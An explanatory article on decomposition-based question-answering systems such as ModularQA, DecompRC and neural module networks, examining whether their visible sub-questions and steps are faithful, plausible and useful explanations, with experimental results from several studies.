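# Do step-by-step question-answering systems explain themselves to people? Pipeline structure and the tests of its explanations

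## Question answering in steps, and what an explanation should do for its reader

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions written in ordinary language, usually by drawing on a collection of documents. Some of these systems split a hard question into easier ones, answer each and combine the results, and they show the user the intermediate questions and answers. Their designers often call them interpretable by construction, meaning that the design makes the intermediate results readable, so the system needs no separate explanation afterward. Readable steps don't necessarily help people, however, and researchers have tested whether those who see the steps understand the system better, predict its failures, or catch and correct its errors.

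*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) gives the example "What year did the band that sang 'With Or Without You' form?" An article about the song may well leave out the year the band formed, so the natural approach is to find the band's name first and then look up the year.

| Sub-question | Sub-answer |
|---|---|
| Which band sang "With Or Without You"? | U2 |
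| What year did U2 form? | 1976 |

This is a multi-hop question, one that seems to require combining two or more facts, often from different documents. Decomposition means splitting it into simpler sub-questions, and a trace is the sequence of steps the reader sees. The sub-question about U2 contains the answer to the sub-question about the song, so a mistake about the song would spoil every later step.

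### Single models, pipelines and chains of thought

An end-to-end model is a single trained model that goes from question to answer without having to show any intermediate result. Given the question about the song, perhaps with some paragraphs of text, it outputs "1976". The user never sees the many calculations in between.

A pipeline system consists of separate components that pass visible intermediate results to one another. One component writes a question, such as "Which band sang 'With Or Without You'?", and another reads the documents and returns "U2". The first component then uses that name in its next question, and the process repeats until the system reaches a final answer. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system, ModularQA.

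Chain of thought can look much the same on the page. It is free-form reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, with no separate components. A model might write that U2 sang the song and that U2 formed in 1976, and then answer "1976". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, puts the process into two formulas:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

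Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning text and $\hat{y}$ the answer. The model produces the reasoning from the question, and then the answer from both the question and the reasoning. Because $x$ is still available at the second stage, the model could get the answer from the question alone, without using $r$. In a pipeline like ModularQA, by contrast, the component that looks up the year receives "What year did U2 form?" and some text, but not the original question.

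Other explanations come into being only after the answer. Sun's name for this order is predict-then-explain:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

The model writes the explanation $z$ after the answer, so $z$ cannot have influenced the answer. Xie and colleagues make a related complaint that end-to-end systems that generate explanations are trained to justify an answer, which gives the user little idea of what the system is good or bad at. An explanation that is part of the computation could have affected the answer, but Sun points out that reasoning text that comes before an answer can still be a rationalisation of it.

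### HotpotQA and DROP

Most studies of step-by-step explanation use questions from one or both of two datasets. One is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which has about 113,000 questions from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). The workers read paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles and wrote questions that needed all of them. They also marked the sentences that establish each answer, so researchers can compare a system's evidence with a person's.

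Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 96,567 questions for *DROP* that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic over a single paragraph, such as which kicker in a football report kicked the most field goals. In 2019 the best existing system scored 32.7% on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 96.4% for expert humans, though these scores are now out of date.

The definition of a multi-hop question includes the word "seems" because some questions collected as multi-hop need only one paragraph. Yang and colleagues sampled the work of their most productive question writers and found some whose questions mostly needed only one. They put all the questions by those writers, 18,089 or about 16% of the dataset, into a separate "easy" training group. A two-step trace for such a question shows more steps than the question required, and the system may have found the answer by a shorter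 route.

The questions also differ in whether one part depends on another. In a hand-checked sample of 100, 42% were like the U2 question, where the reader has to identify a linking person or thing (a "bridge entity") before answering the rest. Others are comparisons, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. The two look-ups in that question are independent, so a wrong count for Jordan does not affect the count for Bryant.

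### Decomposition in current systems

Decomposition is now common practice, mostly with general-purpose language models instead of specially trained components. Least-to-most prompting, a widely known method, has a model break a task into an ordered series of simpler sub-questions. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, distinguishes three kinds of planning. In parallel planning, the system writes all its sub-questions at once. In sequential planning, it writes each one after getting earlier results. In tree-based planning, it explores several branches and drops the poor ones. Parallel planning is fast and suits the comparison of two basketball players, but on the U2 question it can produce a sub-question about a band that the system has not yet identified.

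Retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, use both arrangements. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a language model splits the question without any training for that task, and the system searches on each part. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the sequential pattern, in which the system searches on one sub-question, picks out the key name from the result, and uses it to write the next sub-question. Google uses decomposition in AI Mode, a product for the general public. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, explains that AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out".

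More elaborate systems give the sub-questions to separate agents, which are language models that can run searches and use other tools. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a workflow in which a lead agent divides the query, several search agents work on the parts, and another agent merges their findings. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit record of which sub-questions depend on which others. Its example question asks how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. The system has to find the signing date, the president (Jimmy Carter), his wife (Rosalynn Carter) and her date of birth, and ordinary program code then calculates that she was 51. If an agent had wrongly identified the president as Ronald Reagan, the later steps could have retrieved accurate facts about the wrong woman and subtracted correctly, but the answer would still have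 been wrong. A separate agent therefore checks each finding against its evidence before the system uses it in later steps.

Turali and colleagues also warn that a language model can answer correctly from memory when the evidence it has gathered is insufficient, so they score the saved evidence separately from the answer. This is a new form of an old problem with explanations, that the material they show may not be what produced the answer.

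### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept conflating different virtues of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is how much having the explanation improves a reader's measured performance on a task.

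An explanation can have almost any combination of these properties. Suppose an end-to-end model picks 1976 because it is the only year near the word "formed" in the text, and a separate program then writes out the two steps about U2. The trace is plausible and every line is true, but it is not faithful, because the model never identified who sang the song.

Suppose that a pipeline answers the sub-question about the band with "The Joshua Tree", the album the song appeared on, and then returns 1987, the year the album was released. That trace is faithful to what the pipeline did but not plausible. It is still useful, because a reader who notices the album title will reject the answer. If the pipeline instead correctly found U2 but returned 1980, the year of the band's first album, its trace would be faithful and plausible but of little use to someone who knows nothing about U2, because it would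 look just like the trace of a correct answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent an opposite case, in which an explanation is useful but unfaithful. A system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better decisions in such an experiment are evidence only that convincing explanations tend to accompany correct answers.

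How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. For someone who only needs to know whether to believe the answer "1976", a signal that reliably accompanies correct answers may be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg give the contrasting example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

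For most users of a question-answering system, the practical goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. This is different from trusting the system more. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, a reader who accepts every answer accepts 20 wrong ones. Traces that make this reader more confident in all 100 answers increase trust without improving reliance. Xie and colleagues stress that a general-purpose system's accuracy is likely to vary from one question to the next, so a good overall impression of the system is a weak guide to whether a particular answer is right.

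Designers who say their system gives a genuine explanation could mean that the explanation is faithful, plausible or useful, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A test of faithfulness typically interferes with the system, for example by changing "U2" to another band in the reasoning text and checking whether the answer changes to match. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of such tests. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They apply the same standard to designs presented as inherently interpretable, and they want faithfulness measured in degrees, since any explanation simplifies and will be inaccurate somewhere.

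Plausibility requires human judgement, usually through ratings or comparison with explanations that people wrote. Measuring usefulness requires scoring people on a task with and without the explanation. One such task is forward prediction, where people predict what a system will output or whether it will be right. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, argue for measuring usefulness directly, because a trace can be accurate, faithful and detailed and still leave its reader unable to locate an error.

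### Tests with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use, and researchers still cite its classification. One category, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. It scores an explanation by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses or, for a trace, how closely its sub-questions match a reference set. This is inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in reflects quality.

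Human-grounded evaluation gives real people simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, perform forward prediction, or say how the input would have to change for the system to give a different output. Lay participants can do these tasks, which keeps costs down and allows larger samples. However, the three tasks measure different things. Choosing the better explanation is close to a test of plausibility, whereas forward prediction has a right answer that does not depend on the participant's taste.

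Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses or students who get hints on their homework and then take a test. For a question-answering system, the person might be a fact-checker who has to decide before a deadline whether an answer is fit to publish. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped the same person. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they measure how well the system serves its purpose.

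Researchers have mostly evaluated reasoning methods by answer accuracy. Lim and colleagues list 25 methods for getting language models to reason, several of them based on decomposition, along with the main criteria that earlier work used to judge each one. These criteria include answer accuracy for nearly all the methods, but people's preferences or the quality of the output for only a handful. A method can improve accuracy without making its traces any easier to check.

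## What a built-in structure guarantees about the steps shown

Khot and colleagues present the sub-questions and sub-answers of their system, ModularQA, as a faithful explanation of its reasoning. They base this claim on the system's design, in which the components exchange only text that the user can also read. How much this design guarantees depends on what each component receives and on how the system chooses which steps to show.

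### How ModularQA reaches an answer

A next-question generator, which is a language model, writes one sub-question at a time and chooses which of two answerers should handle it. One answerer is a reading model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of simple factual questions whose answers are short stretches of a given passage. The other is a calculator, an ordinary computer program that can find the difference between two numbers or dates, subtract a percentage from 100, or compare two values and return one of two names. Two equations describe the loop:

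$$\langle t_i, q_i \rangle = \mathbb{D}(q_c, q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

$$a_i = \mathbb{A}_{t_i}(q_i, p)$$

The generator $\mathbb{D}$ takes the original question $q_c$ and all the earlier sub-questions and sub-answers, but not the passage $p$. It produces the next sub-question $q_i$ and a label $t_i$ for the answerer. That answerer, $\mathbb{A}_{t_i}$, uses the sub-question and the passage, without the original question, to return the sub-answer $a_i$. When the generator outputs an end marker, the loop stops and the last sub-answer becomes the system's answer.

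One DROP question is "How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound?" According to the passage, the sector shrank in 2002 and recovered in 2003.

| Sub-question | Answerer | Sub-answer |
|---|---|---|
| In what year did the services sector rebound? | Reading model | 2003 |
| When did the services sector start to take a dip? | Reading model | 2002 |
| diff(2003, 2002) | Calculator | 1 |

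The original question doesn't mention a dip, so a system that only cut questions into pieces could not have produced the sub-question about 2002.

The researchers had no human-written decompositions to train the generator on, so they worked backward from correct answers. The correct answer here is 1, so a program searches the passage for pairs of numbers that differ by 1 and finds 2003 and 2002. It uses these likely intermediate answers as hints. A separate model receives the passage, one hint and the main words of the original question, and writes sub-questions that the hint would answer. The researchers kept only the sub-questions for which the reading model returned the expected answer, filtered the chains further, and trained the generator on what remained. They obtained hints for 89% of questions and a chain leading to the correct answer for 50%.

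Working backward can produce a chain that reaches the right number for the wrong reason, because a passage may contain another pair of years that differ by 1. The filters probably remove some of these chains, since they reject any that add too many new words or leave out too much of the question. Khot and colleagues accept some noise in the hints, which are used only during training.

To answer a new question, ModularQA explores many chains. The generator proposes several opening sub-questions, the answerers respond to them, and the generator extends the more promising chains, with fewer proposals at each step. Each finished chain $u$ gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

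$$\text{score}(u) = \theta(u) + \lambda\,\delta(u), \qquad \lambda = 10$$

$\theta$ is the number of new words in the sub-questions divided by the number of words in the original question, so "dip" counts slightly against the chain in the example. The other term, $\delta$, is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the chain is bad. Since $\lambda$ is 10, a rise of 0.1 in $\delta$ worsens a chain's score as much as adding one new word for every word in the original question. The researchers trained this classifier on chains that they had labelled good or bad by the final answer alone, so a chain that reached the right answer by luck counted as good.

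### Why the answer has to pass through the steps

Suppose the reading model had wrongly given 2001 as the year of the dip. The generator should then write diff(2003, 2001), and the calculator would return 2. The calculator cannot correct the mistake because it receives only those two numbers. If the generator wrote 2002 instead, the user would see a number that didn't match the line above it.

Chain of thought doesn't offer this protection. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. Its answer depends on a calculation that the text doesn't show.

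The argument for systems like ModularQA is strong. The last answerer works without the original question, so that question and all the earlier steps can influence its answer only through the wording of the last sub-question, which the user can read. The structure also helps locate a fault, since either the system produced the wrong sub-question or an answerer gave a wrong answer to a reasonable one.

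The guarantee holds within a chain but doesn't cover the search, which chooses between chains. With 2001 in place of 2002, the chain might have scored worse than a rival chain, and the system might still have answered 1.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for reasoning text to count as a faithful explanation. Each step should matter to the answer (causal relevance), the answer should depend on the steps (causal dependence), the steps should disclose all the critical causes (completeness), and the reasoning should be correct by the relevant standards (soundness). They proposed these conditions for chain of thought, but the conditions also suit pipelines. ModularQA's design guarantees causal dependence, at least on the last sub-question. It guarantees soundness only for the calculator's arithmetic, and it doesn't guarantee completeness or the relevance of every step.

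### What the trace leaves out

Much of ModularQA's accuracy comes from searching through chains that the user never sees. Khot and colleagues switched off the search and had the generator take its most likely sub-question at every step. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 87.9 to 60.2 on DROP and from 61.8 to 42.4 on HotpotQA. They attribute the drop mainly to sub-questions that the chosen answerer can't answer, in cases where a different decomposition would have worked.

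A trace doesn't show why the system chose its chain over the others. In five of the 30 wrong DROP answers that the researchers examined, the classifier had given the correct decomposition a worse score than an incorrect one. The user would see only the chosen chain, though learning that the system had also found another answer would give them good reason to doubt the one shown.

DecompRC, the system in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), makes this choice between readings easier to see. It decomposes a question in several ways and answers each version. A scorer then picks one version based on the full question, each answer and its evidence. In one example, treating the question as two look-ups in a row gave "City of New York", while treating it as two conditions on the same thing gave "Columbia University". The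 scorer chose "City of New York". A person shown only the winning steps might not notice the other reading, and so might not ask which one was right.

The component that selects the material can also make the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which one component, the selector, highlights some words of a text and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers generally accepted such highlights as faithful because they were provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg object that the selector could choose a class based on one phrase, then highlight a different phrase that would lead the predictor to the same class. They call this a dominant selector. The highlighted phrase would still be the predictor's input, but it would not explain why the system chose that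 class.

They also tested whether highlights could carry a hidden signal. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system that judged film reviews as positive or negative, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The design didn't guarantee that the predictor ignored these positions, though the result doesn't prove that it used them.

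ModularQA's chain classifier is in a similar position to the selector because it scores chains that already include their final answers. It could give a chain a high score because the answer looks like the right type, even if the steps are poor. The trace would still accurately record the generator's questions and the answers returned.

The trace also doesn't show how the reading model got from a sub-question to a sub-answer. The reading model is itself an end-to-end model, and it may have returned 2002 only because that was the nearest year to the word "sector". By contrast, anyone can check the calculator's subtraction. Decomposition therefore replaces one large opaque calculation with several smaller ones, which are easier to check only if the reader can judge each sub-answer.

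### Steps that do no work

Some visible steps contribute nothing to the answer. Khot and colleagues print ModularQA's trace for a HotpotQA question that asks which British actor born on 10 July 1977 starred in *12 Years a Slave*. The system first asks who stars in the film and gets "Chiwetel Ejiofor". Without using that answer, it then asks "Who is the British actor born 10 July 1977?" and gets "Chiwetel Umeadi Ejiofor", which becomes the final answer.

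The sub-question about the birth date doesn't mention the film or the name found in the first step. If the reading model had named another cast member in that step, the same second sub-question would still have produced the same final answer. The generator received the name before it wrote the second sub-question, so the name could have influenced the wording, but the steps shown give no evidence that it did.

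This pattern follows from the training method. Questions that place two conditions on one person have no intermediate answer, so the researchers gave both sub-questions the final answer as a hint. One of their filters was supposed to remove chains with unused sub-answers, but it counted a sub-answer as used if any of its words appeared in a later sub-question or in the final answer. For example, "Chiwetel Ejiofor" passes because it shares words with "Chiwetel Umeadi Ejiofor".

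An idle step can still be informative, because a reader may reasonably trust an answer more when two separate look-ups find the same man. However, no component in the loop compares the two names. If they had differed, the system would have returned the second, unless the scoring had favoured another chain.

A later step can be unnecessary too. *SteerSearch* (2026), which concerns search systems that users can steer partway through a response, includes a checking prompt that rejects a decomposition if an intermediate sub-question already points to the correct answer. It also rejects sub-questions that repeat an earlier search without adding a needed fact. The check needs the correct answer as a reference, so it can clean up prepared examples but can't check a live answer in the same way.

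One remedy might be to show which steps feed into which. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested whether language models can identify these dependencies correctly on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference pattern exactly on 98.6% of questions when given the sub-questions and sub-answers. When it had to write the whole decomposition itself, it recovered 89% of the reference dependencies. Llama-3.1-70B was weaker. Even with the steps supplied, it replaced a real dependency with a shortcut on 19.2% of questions, often by linking an early step directly to the final one.

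Liu and colleagues treat these graphs as output and do not claim that they reveal a model's hidden reasoning. A correct graph shows how the sub-questions logically depend on each other, but the model could produce one and still have answered from memory.

### What each component receives

Other systems also show sub-questions and sub-answers but give their components different inputs. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) adds a model that combines the sub-answers at the end. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) prompts one language model to do the work of every component, a method called factored decomposition. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) uses a stricter design, in which one model selects statements from a text and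 another draws a conclusion from them.

| Design | What the answering component receives | Where the final answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ModularQA (Khot and colleagues) | Sub-question and passage | Last sub-answer of the winning chain |
| DecompRC (Min and colleagues) | Sub-question and paragraphs | Winning decomposition, chosen by a scorer that reads the full question |
| Perez and colleagues | Sub-question and paragraphs | A model that reads the full question, the paragraphs and the trace |
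| Factored decomposition (Radhakrishnan and colleagues) | Sub-question only | A model that reads the full question, the answer options and the trace |
| *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* | Selected statements only | Last conclusion |

A built-in structure is much weaker evidence that the steps shown produced the answer when the last component rereads the question, because that component can ignore the trace, as a model using chain of thought can. Experiments by Perez and colleagues show that this can happen with part of a trace. Their final model scored an F1 of 77.0 on HotpotQA without decomposition, 80.1 with sub-questions and sub-answers, and 80.2 when trained with the sub-answers alone. The sub-questions had helped find the sentences that served as sub-answers, but the last component gained nothing from reading the sub-questions themselves.

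This is even more true of the neural module network in Jiang and Bansal (2019), *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, where every module receives a representation of the whole question.

Restricting the component that selects facts can also help. In *Selection-Inference* (2022), a language model initially selected facts by generating them freely, and it often made some up. The researchers found that this undermined the causal role of the trace, so they had the model score the facts already in the text and took the highest-scoring one. This ensured that the selected facts came from the text, although a dominant selector could still choose them to suit a conclusion.

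Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how much the final answer depended on the steps shown. They inserted a mistake into one step, let the model rewrite the later steps, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed on 33.6% of questions with factored decomposition, compared with 9.6% with chain of thought. The figure was 28.7% for an intermediate method, in which the model wrote all the sub-questions and sub-answers in one pass while seeing the original question. Most of the increase on this test came with the question-and-answer format, and only a little more came from answering each sub-question in isolation.

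Isolation mattered more in another test, where the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with the intermediate method, and only 9.2 with factored decomposition. A component that receives only the sub-question can't be influenced by the suggestion. But the last stage also receives the suggestion, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this stage can still ignore sub-answers that don't fit its bias.

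The 33.6% figure also means that about two-thirds of answers did not change despite a mistake in the trace. An unchanged answer is a sign of unfaithfulness only when the mistake should have changed it, and some of these answers should have stayed the same. For example, one test question asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the trace gives the years as 1996 and 2004. Changing 1996 to 1998 makes that step false, but the correct answer is still "yes".

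Recent systems vary just as much. *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) uses nearly the same loop as ModularQA, with a prompt that supplies the original question and the earlier answers and asks for the next simple sub-question. In *Hi-Q* (2026), the prompt for answering sub-questions also includes the original question and only instructs the model not to answer it. The model may well comply, but the separation depends on its doing so, whereas ModularQA's design guarantees it.

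*RASER* (2026) moves further from the original idea. Its model first produces a direct answer, then proposes intermediate facts with that answer in the prompt. The final stage receives the question, the retrieved text and the intermediate facts, with an instruction to treat those facts as authoritative. The model could therefore propose facts that happen to suit its earlier answer. A user who saw them laid out as steps would probably assume that they came before the direct answer.

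### The price in accuracy

ModularQA's restrictions made it somewhat less accurate. In 2020, it scored an F1 of 87.9 on DROP, against 91.6 for NumNet+V2, and 61.8 on HotpotQA, against 75.5 for Quark. NumNet+V2 and Quark were leading end-to-end systems at the time. The DROP comparison covers only the kinds of question ModularQA could handle, which made up less than a fifth of the training data. On HotpotQA, 65% of its errors came from sub-questions with several answers or a yes-or-no answer, which its answerers could not handle. Khot and colleagues also suspect that Quark benefited from shortcuts in the dataset.

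The restrictions had some advantages too. ModularQA scored 63.3 and NumNet+V2 56.2 on DROP questions that experts had slightly altered to expose systems that rely on shortcuts. ModularQA also scored slightly higher when both systems trained on a fifth of the usual examples.

These scores are now out of date, but isolating the steps can still lower accuracy. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models decompositions that people had checked, and had the models answer from memory. In one condition, the models saw each sub-question without the original question or the other steps. Smaller models mostly gained from this, and Llama-3.3-70B improved by 22.8 points on one set of questions. But GPT-5.1 lost 3.0 points on HotpotQA and 7.8 on MuSiQue compared with answering directly. Bad planning can't explain these losses, because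 the decompositions were sound.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of each stage's input by running two versions of the same four-stage pipeline on mathematics problems. In the first, each later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the second, it also received the original problem. Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second, while a single call to the same model solved 79.5%. The newer gemma-4-12B still scored 37 percentage points lower in the first version than in the second.

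Much of the damage came from what the early stages left out. In a related three-stage pipeline, one stage had to list the numerical quantities in a problem. Instructing that stage to also keep the stated relationships between the quantities reduced gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. ModularQA is less exposed to this kind of loss than a pipeline that passes along a single message, because its answerers can always reread the passage and its generator can always reread the question.

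Designers who want the accuracy back can make the intermediate messages more complete, which keeps the answer dependent on them but gives the user more to read. Or they can show the later stages the original problem again. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, this typically recovered more than half of the accuracy gap to a single call, but it also lets the last stage reach the answer without using the steps.

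## Checks of whether each step does what it says

A label such as "find the dogs" describes what a step is for. The design of a system can ensure that the step's output feeds into the answer, but training determines what the step does. Researchers can check whether steps match their labels without testing readers, by comparing each intermediate output with what a person would expect from the label.

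### Neural module networks

A neural module network turns a question or sentence into a small program, then runs the program using trained components called modules. Each module is meant for one simple operation. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested such networks on NLVR2, a dataset in which the system sees two images and decides whether a sentence describes them correctly. "All the dogs are black" becomes this program:

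```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the find module should pick out every dog, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. The program then counts both groups and answers "true" if the counts are equal. If there are two dogs and only one is black, the counts are 2 and 1, so the answer is "false".

The modules pass probabilities to one another. An object detector first proposes 36 boxes around things in each image. To count black dogs, the find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, the filter module should lower that probability if the dog isn't black, and the count module turns the probabilities into a number.

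Training usually checks only whether the network's final answer is right, so find can learn to pick out just the black dogs, leaving filter nothing to remove. In one example, find missed one of the dogs, but the network still correctly answered "false". With only the black dog picked out, the two counts should have been equal and the answer "true", so the later modules were probably using other information from the image. A reader who trusted find's output would miscount the dogs.

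### How far the modules strayed from their labels

Earlier work had mostly judged modules from a few examples, though in 2018 Hu and colleagues asked people to rate the steps and use them to detect failures. Subramanian and colleagues instead had experts mark the correct boxes for every step in 536 image examples. The researchers gave the networks correct programs, so any errors came from the modules.

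Precision $P$ is the share of a module's chosen boxes that match the experts' boxes, and recall $R$ is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The researchers call this kind of agreement module-wise faithfulness. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from the detector's boxes, and some of the experts' boxes had no close match among them.

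| Network | Answer accuracy | Step-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simple sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that merges overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Merging counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Merging counter, extra training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Merging counter, isolated words and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the most accurate answers had by far the least accurate steps. Combining all the changes raised the step score to 0.47, about half the maximum, but lowered answer accuracy by 2.5 points. An end-to-end model with no modules reached 71.7% accuracy, so designers who cared only about accuracy had no reason to prefer modules with more accurate steps.

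The score of 0.11 depends on the scoring method, so it doesn't mean that the modules were right 11% of the time. When the researchers stopped penalising boxes that partly overlapped the right object, the flexible network's score rose to 0.25 and the best network's to 0.62. Two other ways of averaging also changed the scores, but the best network stayed well ahead each time.

A low score also doesn't show whether a module is doing the wrong job or doing the right job badly. The Find module scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the dataset. It may well have been doing the right job but recognising safety pins poorly. The reader gets a wrong step either way, but better object recognition would fix the problem only if the module is doing the right job.

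### Why a weaker counter helped

The flexible counter received the boxes' probabilities along with visual features, which are numbers describing each box's appearance, so it could learn to recognise and count the right objects by itself. In one example it correctly counted three objects although find's probabilities were meaningless for most of the boxes. Once the counter can do this, training the system to give correct final answers does little to improve find.

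The simple sum just adds up the probabilities:

$$\text{count} = \sum_i p_i$$

The summing counter, which adds up the boxes' probabilities, has nothing to learn and no access to the image. If the right count is 2 and the probabilities add up to 5, training can correct the error only by changing the probabilities, so it has to adjust find and filter. However, the summing counter counts two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a 5% probability each add up to a count of one. The merging counter learns to handle both problems using fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, and it doesn't receive the visual features either.

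ModularQA's calculator is reliable for a similar reason: a component that receives very little can't take over another component's work.

The other two changes addressed find and filter directly. Language models represent each word in a way that reflects its neighbours, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, and find may then select only red cars. To prevent this, the researchers hid the other words from the module. They also trained find and filter beforehand on another dataset, using the correct boxes as training targets.

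### The same test on text

For questions from DROP, the modules choose words in a passage instead of boxes in an image. The researchers marked the correct stretches of text for each step in 215 questions, and scored each module by how much probability $p$ it gave to the words in each correct stretch $s_i$:

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

Lower scores are better. A module that puts all its probability on a single correct stretch scores 0. But if there are three correct stretches, even an ideal module has to divide its probability among them, and its score can't fall below about 3.3. The measure is good for comparing networks on the same questions, but it doesn't show how close a network is to perfect.

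Extra supervision for the modules that find numbers and dates improved the step score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). Answer quality also rose slightly, from an F1 of 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the step score to 8.4. Without a module for picking the largest number, the find module has to pick out the longest touchdown when a question asks for it, although its label says it finds all the touchdowns.

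Some versions of the network also had a module that could take an answer straight from the passage, with no visible reasoning. Removing it improved the step score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks whose modules do their proper jobs cope better with new kinds of question. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues tested networks on longer programs, programs with more filters and new combinations of modules, and the network with the least faithful steps tended to do best. On DROP, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the F1 from 32.3 to 78.3, though the supervision may have helped in ways other than making the steps more faithful.

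Newer systems often have a language model write the program. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *ViUniT* that when such systems answer visual questions correctly, the program is still wrong 33% of the time.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Researchers can test systems without modules by asking them the sub-questions separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) did this in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …*, using 1,000 HotpotQA questions and three leading systems of the time, including DecompRC. A program split each question in two, and people checked and corrected its output.

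One question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film it was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues suggest it had simply matched the words "Guns N Roses" to nearby text containing the year.

Each system got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly. These figures require an exact match, so "1986 to 2013" is marked wrong if the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". Under a more lenient rule, the range is 38% to 49%. In the most common failure, as in the film example, the system missed the linking person or thing but still got the final answer.

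This is good evidence that a system can answer a question correctly and still fail at the steps a person would expect behind the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the systems reached their answers. They had trained on long questions, so short ones may have been unfamiliar, although one of the three did slightly better on the sub-questions. Tang and colleagues also put the correct film into the second sub-question. A pipeline that used its own first answer would have put *True Lies* there instead, and might well have given a different year.

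Current models are more consistent. In experiments by Madhwal and colleagues, when GPT-5.1 answered a HotpotQA question correctly when asked directly, the answer it reached through separate sub-questions matched about six times as often as it differed. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the ratio was about three to one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results, because the models answered from memory and the comparison covered only final answers. In one of the disagreements, a model gave the right answer directly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts, which suggests a shortcut like the one in the Guns N' Roses example.

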